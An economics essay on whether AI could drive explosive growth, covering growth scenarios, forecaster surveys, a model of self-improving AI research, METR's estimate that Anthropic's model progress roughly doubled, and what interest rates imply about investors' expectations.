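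The five requirements are not independent, since anything that made automation fast would probably help research too. If each had a 70 percent chance, the chance of all five holding would therefore probably be higher than the 17 percent that independence would imply. They may not all be necessary either. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with very little help from faster research in the wider economy, although Korinek and colleagues say that they build any gains from self-improving AI into their assumption about how good AI gets.

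### What Anthropic's scenarios require

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios differ little in yearly growth through 2027, but much more by 2030.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Share of people's tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Extra capital | 0% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
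| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI goes from doing 1.4 percent of tasks in mid-2026 to 30 percent three and a half years later. Its use would have to multiply by about 2.4 each year. AI companies' revenue has recently grown faster than that, while the share of firms using AI has multiplied by only about 1.35 each year. Revenue can grow faster than the share of firms using AI because firms that already have it can use it more. The extreme scenario would still need many firms that now use AI for a few emails to give it a large part of their work.

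The extra capital looks harder to get. Korinek and colleagues start with capital worth 3.5 years of GDP, so 56 percent more is worth almost two years of GDP. If most of it came by 2030, Americans or foreign investors would have to put more than half of GDP into additional machines and buildings every year. The $725 billion that the four big technology firms planned to spend in 2026 is about 2.4 percent of GDP.

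Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow more in response to AI than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. Their reason is that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which a world market can finance and companies can build in a year or two. But this does not explain where so much investment would come from. TFP in the extreme scenario is only 13 percent higher than without AI, and extra capital accounts for most of the remaining rise in GDP. With much less extra capital, the same AI would add perhaps half as much to output.

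The substantial scenario requires a much smaller investment boom and is closer to what the public expects. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August, and when they ran the median answers through their model, the result was near that scenario. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

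### Growth of 50 to 100 percent a year

In the scenario *AI 2040*, the economy grows by 50 to 100 percent a year. One year of growth at 50 percent equals about 20 years at the current rate, and one year at 100 percent equals about 35.

James Pethokoukis, who writes Faster, Please! and describes himself as pro-growth, thinks mainstream forecasts hardly resemble the transformation that Silicon Valley promises. He notes that even Goldman Sachs, about the most bullish of the big banks, projects growth of just over 2 percent. Such forecasts are evidence against *AI 2040* as a prediction. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI became as capable as in the scenario, because banks base them on how capable they expect AI to be.

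AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy on an objection that applies even to very capable AI. Growth of 20 percent a year would fit about 90 years of progress into a decade, and 90 years was enough to go "from covered wagons to rocket ships". At 50 percent a year, a decade would contain about two centuries of progress. Clancy doubts that growth models are informative so far outside historical experience, because economists choose simplifications that matter little in ordinary times but could become decisive at such speeds.

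The growth formula for a fully automated economy implies that very fast growth would require much more productive machines than today's. Suppose people invested half of everything they produced, and equipment lost 10 percent of its value each year. For the economy to grow 50 percent a year, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.20 a year, about four times what it does now. For 100 percent growth, it would have to produce $2.20. Some factories may produce that much, but power stations, mines and roads would have to as well, or they would limit growth.

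### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast American growth under different assumptions about AI. In the "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish research that takes years in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory, and all of this costs no more than human work and is just as reliable. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. These are the median forecasts of yearly growth if it happens:

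| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Every group's median for the first period is below 4 percent, but this is weaker evidence against fast growth than it seems, because the scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030 and the growth figures cover the five years before then. Even someone who firmly expects explosive growth might expect little of it before the scenario's robots are available.

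The later period is a better test, and only the economists' median stays below 4 percent there. But if AI doubled output between 2031 and 2040 and growth then slowed as the remaining bottlenecks took over, the survey's growth forecasts would not reflect the boom at all, while forecasts of the level of GDP in 2050 would.

Karger and colleagues also used the survey to study why people disagree about long-run growth. Most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how capable AI will become. Cunningham had argued the opposite. If Karger and colleagues are right, the two sides will keep disagreeing until AI's effects show up in the economy, even if AI models improve. But the respondents finished the survey in February 2026, before the year's largest advances, and some may have changed their minds.

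Moll and Imas think people at AI companies expect too much growth mainly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. A programmer who has seen agents take over most of the coding in her office may easily imagine the same happening in hospitals and hotels. The economists could be making the reverse mistake, since universities have changed less.

### Moll's bet

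Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms that he and four other people agreed in August. The fast-growth side wins if, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent in a year. The rise is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, and two other pairs bet on the same terms. Across the three bets, the stakes total $60,000 for fast growth and $240,000 against.

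At these odds, each side breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent. Moll's willingness to bet therefore shows only that he thinks the chance is lower than that, not that he considers fast growth absurd. MacAskill presumably thinks the chance is higher, but if he won, $40,000 might matter little to people who had all become much richer. The terms partly address this by sending his winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, where the money might matter more.

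The threshold is also higher than the growth Moll and Imas call extremely unlikely, so growth of 12 percent in 2032 would contradict their essay, but Moll would still win $10,000 from MacAskill. Anthropic's extreme scenario would narrowly pass the threshold. Its 15.4 percent growth is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to an ordinary yearly rise of nearly 17 percent, or about 16 percent per person.

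## Could AI that does AI research get around these limits?

The bottlenecks that slow the wider economy are in hospitals, courts, building sites and the many firms that have to change how they work. AI research has fewer of them. It takes place at a small number of companies whose staff write code all day, and these companies build the tools their own researchers use. AI agents can also start new experiments without waiting for patients to recover, as medical researchers often must. AI could therefore speed up AI research for years before it raised GDP much.

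This reply does not refute most of the economists' case. They model how an economy would use AI of a given ability, and the reply is that this ability could rise much faster than they assume. But AI research also has slow steps. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, experiments need scarce chips, and training a new model can take months. An intelligence explosion requires AI to add research effort faster than these obstacles grow.

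### A model of research that feeds itself

A short equation from growth economics shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, such as how much useful work it gets out of one chip, and let *E* be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × E^L × A^(−B),

where *k* sets the overall speed. *L* measures how much extra effort helps. If *L* is 0.6, twice the effort raises the pace by only 52 percent, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same machines. *B* measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If *B* is 0.5, then each time the software gets twice as good, the same researchers improve it 29 percent more slowly.

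Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in step with *A* and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(L − B).

Each doubling of quality takes 2^(B − L) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *L* is greater than *B* and continues more and more slowly if *L* is smaller. The table assumes that *B* is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

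| *L* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time to become about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 11% longer | 31 months | 16.7 years |
| 0.5 | Same length | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 7% shorter | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 29% shorter | 16 days | 3.3 years |

In the last two rows, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. With *L* at 0.6, the total is 12/(1 − 0.933), or 179 months, so the software would become infinitely good after about 15 years. With *L* at 1, this would take about 3.4 years. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

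An explosion in this sense can also be hard to notice early on. With *L* at 0.6, software gets about 59 times better in the first five years, compared with 32 times if the pace never changed. People could reasonably mistake that for a temporary period of fast progress.

The equation assumes that doubling software quality doubles research effort. If better software also makes each AI researcher cleverer, effort could more than double. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a fuller model and ask whether such feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

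### Do harder ideas rule out an explosion?

Sceptics often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries. In each one, effort was rising and results per researcher were falling. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the end of the period this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

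This sounds like bad news for an intelligence explosion, but it's close to the opposite. When the pace stays steady, extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so the ratio of *L* to *B* equals the number of times quality doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, transistor density doubled about 21 times. That puts *L* at about five times *B*. Ideas did get harder to find, but the chips improved far more than the research effort grew. If better chips had somehow produced proportionally more chip researchers, progress would have sped up. (Some of the credit probably belongs to better equipment, in which case the ratio for researchers alone is lower.)

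Other economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues followed American firms' patents over 46 years. They found that patents per researcher had increased and that the link between patents and growth was fairly stable. They attributed the slowdown in growth to changes in output unrelated to patenting. But patents are a poor measure of ideas, because firms can learn to file more of them for the same amount of invention. In AI research, people can instead measure how well the product works.

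Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same test to AI, considering an explosion driven by better software alone, with no new chips. From 2012 to 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, one estimate of the doubling time is eight months, with an interval from five to 14. A rougher estimate is that the cost of running them halves every 3.6 months. Forethought settles on an efficiency doubling time of about six months for both training and running. It judges that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put *L* above *B*.

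Progress in computing is uneven, however. According to the same report, close to half of the classes of algorithm in one broad survey had hardly improved for decades. Language-model research may be an unusually productive field, or just a young one with many easy discoveries left. If it is just young, *B* could rise as the field matures, and a loop that began above the threshold could end below it.

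### Can extra researchers make up for scarce chips?

A more serious weakness is that the test compares progress only with the number of researchers, so it attributes all of the progress to adding researchers, even though their computing power has also grown enormously.

Suppose software efficiency has doubled every six months, the number of researchers every 18 months, and the computing power for experiments every six months. If researchers and computing power matter equally, total effort has doubled about 1.33 times a year while software efficiency has doubled twice, so the ratio of *L* to *B* is 1.5, well above the threshold. Now suppose AI multiplies the researchers but the number of chips stays fixed. Because only half of the effort is growing, the relevant ratio falls to 0.75, and progress slows down.

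Forethought answers that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as many chips as before, a company can run two where it used to run one, so the effective supply of computing power grows along with the supply of researchers. In the example, this restores the ratio to 1.5. The argument is weaker if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments on models about as large as the best current ones. Those models keep growing, so efficiency gains might never increase the number of useful experiments.

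How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. If the two have equal weight and a company gets 100 times as much research labour with the same chips, its research effort rises 30-fold at an elasticity of 2, tenfold at 1, and only about twofold at 0.5. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in 2025 from data on four AI companies. Researchers and chips were good substitutes in one version of their model but complements in another, which allowed for the growing size of the best AI models. If they are complements, a shortage of either would hold research back. The data do not show which version is right.

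OpenAI's researchers would give up a larger share of their team's staff than of its computing power to keep their coding agents, which suggests that they find computing power scarcer than staff. AI could still help by choosing better experiments. A researcher who can tell in advance which half of her ideas will fail needs half as much computing power, but current agents are weakest at this kind of judgement.

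Training time also limits the loop. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train, there can be at most four generations a year, however many ideas the AI researchers have. A company could use more efficient software to train a similar model in six weeks, but it would give up some of the improvement from a longer run. Forethought expects these limits to slow an explosion but doubts they would always prevent one.

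### What METR found at Anthropic

Theory can't establish whether *L* is greater than *B*, so the most useful evidence comes from inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into the company from 12 August to 29 October. These staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models.

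On METR's main public measure, Anthropic's capability index (the AECI), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

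The scores include models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. These models matter because the scores of the public models alone could show a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors, and a sceptic could argue that progress was otherwise continuing at its old rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump might come from an unusually large model and that progress could slow again afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar objection to METR's estimate. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports his calculation that allowing for Mythos's bigger training run reduces the acceleration from about 2 to 1.4.

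If Mythos were a one-time jump, later models should have returned to the old slope. thezvi argues that the three internal models rule out a one-time jump. They are evidence against one, but three models finished within about four months are a short series, and they may share Mythos's larger size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also says that redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the test scores were not METR's main reason for the conclusion.

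Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on details of the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4, the same figure Ord reached in a separate calculation. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of its recent rise is catching up with competitors. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's look worse than they are. If the first explanation is right, the twofold figure is misleading as an estimate of AI's effect, because a company can catch up by copying methods that others have already found. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

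METR lists further reasons it might be wrong, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. The AECI concentrates on tasks with verifiable answers, so AI may have improved less at messier work. But the index has also sometimes understated progress. For example, AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

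In August, METR had found no clear acceleration in public measures of algorithmic efficiency. One explanation it suggested was that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret. The assessment makes that explanation look more plausible, at least at Anthropic.

### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement much more than METR would like. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

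Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but METR has read it, and METR had criticized Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were crude. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. People who change their minds after seeing evidence are more persuasive than people who already agreed with the conclusion, although METR's staff still disagree about what the evidence means.

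Anthropic had been slow to accept the figure. It plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, a threshold it set itself. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with the models it had in mid-July.

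Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, Rodriguez reports. The admission is more credible because it brings inconvenient security measures for the company. But Anthropic also has something to gain from it, because it suggests to investors that the company's technology is improving extraordinarily fast.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A company can improve its models faster without help from AI, for example by hiring better researchers, buying a large collection of data or making one important discovery. METR thinks that such causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but that they can't explain why the faster pace has lasted. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The timing fits, since progress sped up around the time Claude became able to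 write code by itself for hours. By August, Claude was also doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. But most of AI's contribution still comes from helping people.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's guess into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. One way to get this figure is to divide the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation shows how much depends on METR's two estimates:

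| Total pace, compared with before | Due to AI, if it causes 80% | Due to AI, if it causes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 times | 1.14 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.31 times | 1.18 times |
| 2 times | 1.74 times | 1.41 times |
| 3 times | 2.41 times | 1.73 times |

Making total progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than a 1.7-fold rise in researchers' productivity. If training compute has grown no faster than before, software has to account for the whole speed-up. For example, if software and compute each contributed half of the earlier progress, software must now be improving three times as fast for total progress to double.

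Anthropic's staff report even larger gains. In informal polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. This was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

In the research model, these reports weaken the case for an explosion, though they seem to strengthen it. If AI causes 80 percent of a threefold speed-up in software, again on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 3^0.8, or about 2.4 times. If a 12-fold gain in research labour produced that contribution, *L* would be only about 0.35, the case in the first table where progress slows down. If the true gain was threefold, *L* would be about 0.8, well above the *B* of 0.5 in that table. For a given speed-up, a smaller true gain per researcher therefore implies stronger feedback from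 further AI help.

The 12-fold figure is also very recent, and productive researchers may need months to turn their ideas into higher test scores. With the sixfold gain reported for Mythos 5, *L* is about 0.49. Its closeness to 0.5 means little because *B* is a guess.

There are good reasons to doubt gains of six or 12 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold gain very unlikely. For a gain that large, AI would have to be worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work without AI but at four times their normal speed in everything they do, including meetings and thinking. Staff may also be counting work that they would have skipped without AI.

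Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead tried to estimate the gain from the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, he infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. His colleagues at METR disagree. He assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code, which is questionable because Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools multiplied lines of code by 17 but releases by only 1.3.

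### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027?

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts much earlier. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50 percent. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

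They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

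The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, because all of them rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If the acceleration is closer to 1.3 than to 2, or if catching up with competitors explains much of it, several of these dates would all move later. The productivity reports also come from the kind of survey that METR criticised in May.

The February date deserves the least confidence. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress would have sped up 1.7-fold by November. To get the new date, Lifland and colleagues discarded every simulated future that did not match the assessment. The remaining futures are the model's most extreme, and a model that gave such low odds to what METR found may not predict well what comes next. Lifland and colleagues themselves say that the model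 went wrong, that they haven't worked out why, and that they published quickly because the matter seemed urgent.

A low prior probability is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR would report an AI-attributable acceleration this large 80 percent of the time if it were real, and 20 percent of the time if the true figure were much lower. Someone who had given the acceleration a 4 percent chance of being real should then raise that to about 14 percent. To conclude that it is probably real, Lifland and colleagues had to trust METR's evidence more than this or stop trusting their own model. Distrusting the model is reasonable, since most forecasts of AI progress in the past 18 months were too low, but it leaves them depending heavily on an assessment whose best evidence only METR and Anthropic staff can read.

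Evidence from other companies gives less support for a date in 2027. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person several hours, and Google finds no significant end-to-end speedup in its AI research. Anthropic could be ahead of both, but if AI had nearly doubled the pace of research there, its closest competitors should see a similar effect fairly soon.

### Rising costs and a weak loop

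The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasise that each further gain in AI is harder to achieve than the last. In the research model, *B* represents this rising difficulty, which does not by itself stop an explosion. For example, if each doubling of software quality takes 40 percent more research work than the one before, but the better software does twice as much useful research in the same time, the next doubling takes 30 percent less time. Progress would slow only if each doubling took more than twice as much work as the one before.

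Their point is stronger when each gain requires more chips rather than more research work. AI can supply more researchers by copying itself, but the copies need chips to run on, and it can't copy those. If each gain needs twice as much computing power as the last and better software gets only 50 percent more out of each chip, a company has to buy a third more chips for each gain to keep up the same pace. It can do that while investors are willing to fund it, but progress then depends on the supply of money and factories, and the bottlenecks of the wider economy apply again.

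Ramez Naam argued in September that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak for an explosion. If that means *L* is a fifth to a tenth of *B*, then with *B* at 0.5, each doubling of software quality would take 32 to 37 percent longer than the last, even after AI had taken over all the research. METR's later assessment is some evidence against so weak a loop, but it doesn't refute him, because effort and pace both jump when companies first hand their research to AI, and an explosion requires the pace to keep rising after that.

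Suppose *L* is 0.35 and *B* is 0.5, so the loop is too weak, and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. Software then improves 2.24 times as fast as before, which is close to what METR found for Anthropic's overall progress. After that, each doubling takes 11 percent longer than the last, until the pace is back where it started. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, which would favour the stronger loop, but it isn't confident in those signs.

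Even the weak loop in this example would make the software about 215 times better by the time the pace returned to its original level, about five years later. The original researchers would have needed about 33 years to get that far by themselves.

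## Does slow economic change mean that superintelligence, or its danger, is far off?

AI software could become hundreds of times better inside a few companies while national output grew at its usual pace. People who infer from weak productivity growth that superintelligence is distant therefore need an argument that connects the two. It usually goes something like this:

1. If superintelligence were about three years away, today's AI would already be doing a great deal of paid work.
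2. If AI were doing a great deal of paid work, productivity would be growing fast.
3. Productivity is not growing fast.
4. Therefore, superintelligence is not about three years away.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise is true if we exclude growth that comes from workers and machines being busier. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck cites adjusted growth of only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. The second premise is reasonable, except for the lags that the productivity J-curve describes.

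The first premise is the weak one because it assumes that AI gains abilities gradually and that firms pay for each ability as it arrives. Mathematics is a counterexample. In July 2025 the best AI could solve about 5 percent of Epoch AI's hardest problems, and hardly anyone paid for original mathematics by AI. Fourteen months later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Nobody could have predicted this from sales of AI mathematics in 2025.

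Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion that research on electrification and computerised machinery suggests a technology does little for a particular use until it passes some threshold of usefulness. Productivity in that use then rises quickly for a short time. If AI works the same way, output will be much the same whether AI is just below the threshold for most jobs or far below it.

### How much should weak growth change anyone's mind?

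Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that superintelligence is three years away. If it is, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance of seeing weak growth today, because the most important progress would be happening inside AI companies. If it isn't, she puts the chance of weak growth at 95 percent. After seeing weak growth, her probability should be

(0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.32 / 0.89 = 36 percent.

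That is a fall of only four points, because weak growth is nearly as likely on one view as on the other.

The same facts are stronger evidence against the claim that the economy will transform within five years. A transformation needs firms to reorganise, utilities to build power stations and investors to pay for it, and all of that should start years in advance. If a coming transformation had only a 40 percent chance of starting this slowly, the same calculation would cut the probability of a transformation within five years from 40 percent to 22 percent.

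| Chance of weak growth now, if the claim is true | A 40% probability becomes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 40% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 40% | 22% |
| 10% | 7% |

All these inputs are illustrative, and the 40 percent may be too low if GDP is the only evidence. Anthropic's three scenarios barely differ in growth before 2028, even though one ends in a boom. The better evidence against a transformation by 2031 is that most firms still use AI lightly and that the boom would require an enormous amount of new capital.

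### Does AI lack abilities that research needs?

Sceptics have a better argument than the productivity figures. Employers would pay a lot for an AI that could do an accountant's job for a month without help, but nobody sells one, perhaps because current systems are bad at keeping track of long projects, noticing their own mistakes and setting priorities. Researchers need those skills too. If AI earns little in offices because it lacks them, it will also struggle to invent its successor, and the 80 percent in the example should be much lower.

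Ramez Naam's evidence that AI automates only short pieces of OpenAI's research supports this argument. It is more informative than GDP because OpenAI can use agents in its own research without waiting for slow customers or regulators. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are more informative for a similar reason. A client would accept good work from anyone, yet the best agent still failed five times out of six.

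But AI can fail to earn money for reasons unrelated to its ability. An AI that wrote perfect court judgments would earn nothing from them while the law required a human judge. Only the failures that would remain without such obstacles are evidence of how close superintelligence is.

Research may also depend less on the abilities AI lacks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks AI research resembles mathematics. In his view, it has many easy discoveries left for anyone persistent enough to combine ideas from neighbouring fields, and AI can practise it thousands of times because the results can be checked. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. An AI that worked ten times as fast for all 168 hours of the week would do about 42 times as much as a person working 40 hours, which is close to his estimate. This applies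 only to thinking and coding, though, because an automated researcher would still have to wait a month for a month-long training run.

Patel's comparison is most convincing for small experiments that can be scored quickly. It is less convincing for deciding which idea deserves OpenAI's largest training run, a decision the company's researchers still think people make better.

If research and office work depend on the same abilities that AI lacks, AI should improve at both together, and so far it has. Within eight months, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold, and OpenAI's agents more than doubled their success rate on the longer research tasks. These gains partly support the sceptics' view that both kinds of work need the same abilities, but they are also evidence that AI is acquiring those abilities quickly.

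### What interest rates say about investors' expectations

Bond investors have money at stake, so their expectations may be more reliable than those of people who write about AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate to learn what those investors expect.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save now and might prefer to borrow. If many people felt that way, lenders would be scarce and real interest rates would rise. People who expected AI to kill everyone would have little reason to save either. Expecting either fast growth or extinction should therefore raise rates, so the test works whichever one investors expect.

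In its simplest form, the relationship is

r = ρ + θg,

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, θ is people's aversion to uneven consumption, and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1. Growth of 1 percent a year then gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 5 percent risk would raise the rate from 2 percent to about 7.

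Real rates are far below 31 percent. Chow and colleagues described 2 percent as not far from the level in advanced economies in late 2023. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of the long-run American rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI is unlikely in that time or the market is badly wrong.

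But low interest rates are compatible with a modest chance of a boom. Suppose consumption grows 1 percent a year for five years, then either 1 percent or 30 percent a year for the next five. A bond that pays $1 in ten years is worth about 82 cents today if growth stays at 1 percent, and 19 cents if the boom comes, because people will then be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. If the boom has a 10 percent chance, the bond is worth about 76 cents, a yield of 2.8 percent.

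| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 16.5% |

A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years would raise the yield to only about 3 percent. Bond yields are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but poor evidence that they consider it absurd.

The formula is also a problem for the cautious side. If Moll and Imas's preferred baseline meant per-person growth of 4 percent, the formula would imply real interest rates of about 5 percent. Either bond investors expect much slower growth than Moll and Imas do, or the formula leaves out something important.

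### Why the interest-rate test may fail

The interest-rate argument leaves out new products, among other things. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of the same. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2035 has a strong reason to save, even if she also expects to be rich by then. If enough people did the same, their saving would push interest rates down. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but note that the fear of extinction would raise rates anyway.

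People may also save to own a share of the machines. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that when AI takes over work, the income goes to households in proportion to their wealth. In the model, households compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent. But according to Blockworks, a second paper by Maresca reaches the opposite result, with the safe rate falling almost to zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Interest rates are hard to use as an indicator when their direction depends on such details of the model.

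Interest rates move for many other reasons. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows large jumps in real yields after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the start of the US-Iran war.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate AI's effect on bond yields by looking at yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the simple theory, impressive new models should raise yields. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

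Taken at face value, this means that investors respond to good news about AI by expecting less growth. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowers expected consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year. If those declines lasted, 30 releases would have lowered it by about 1.5 points, and investors would now expect hardly any growth. The model also allows for another explanation, that each release made investors less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of unlimited abundance, but this seems just as strange when progress has come sooner than expected.

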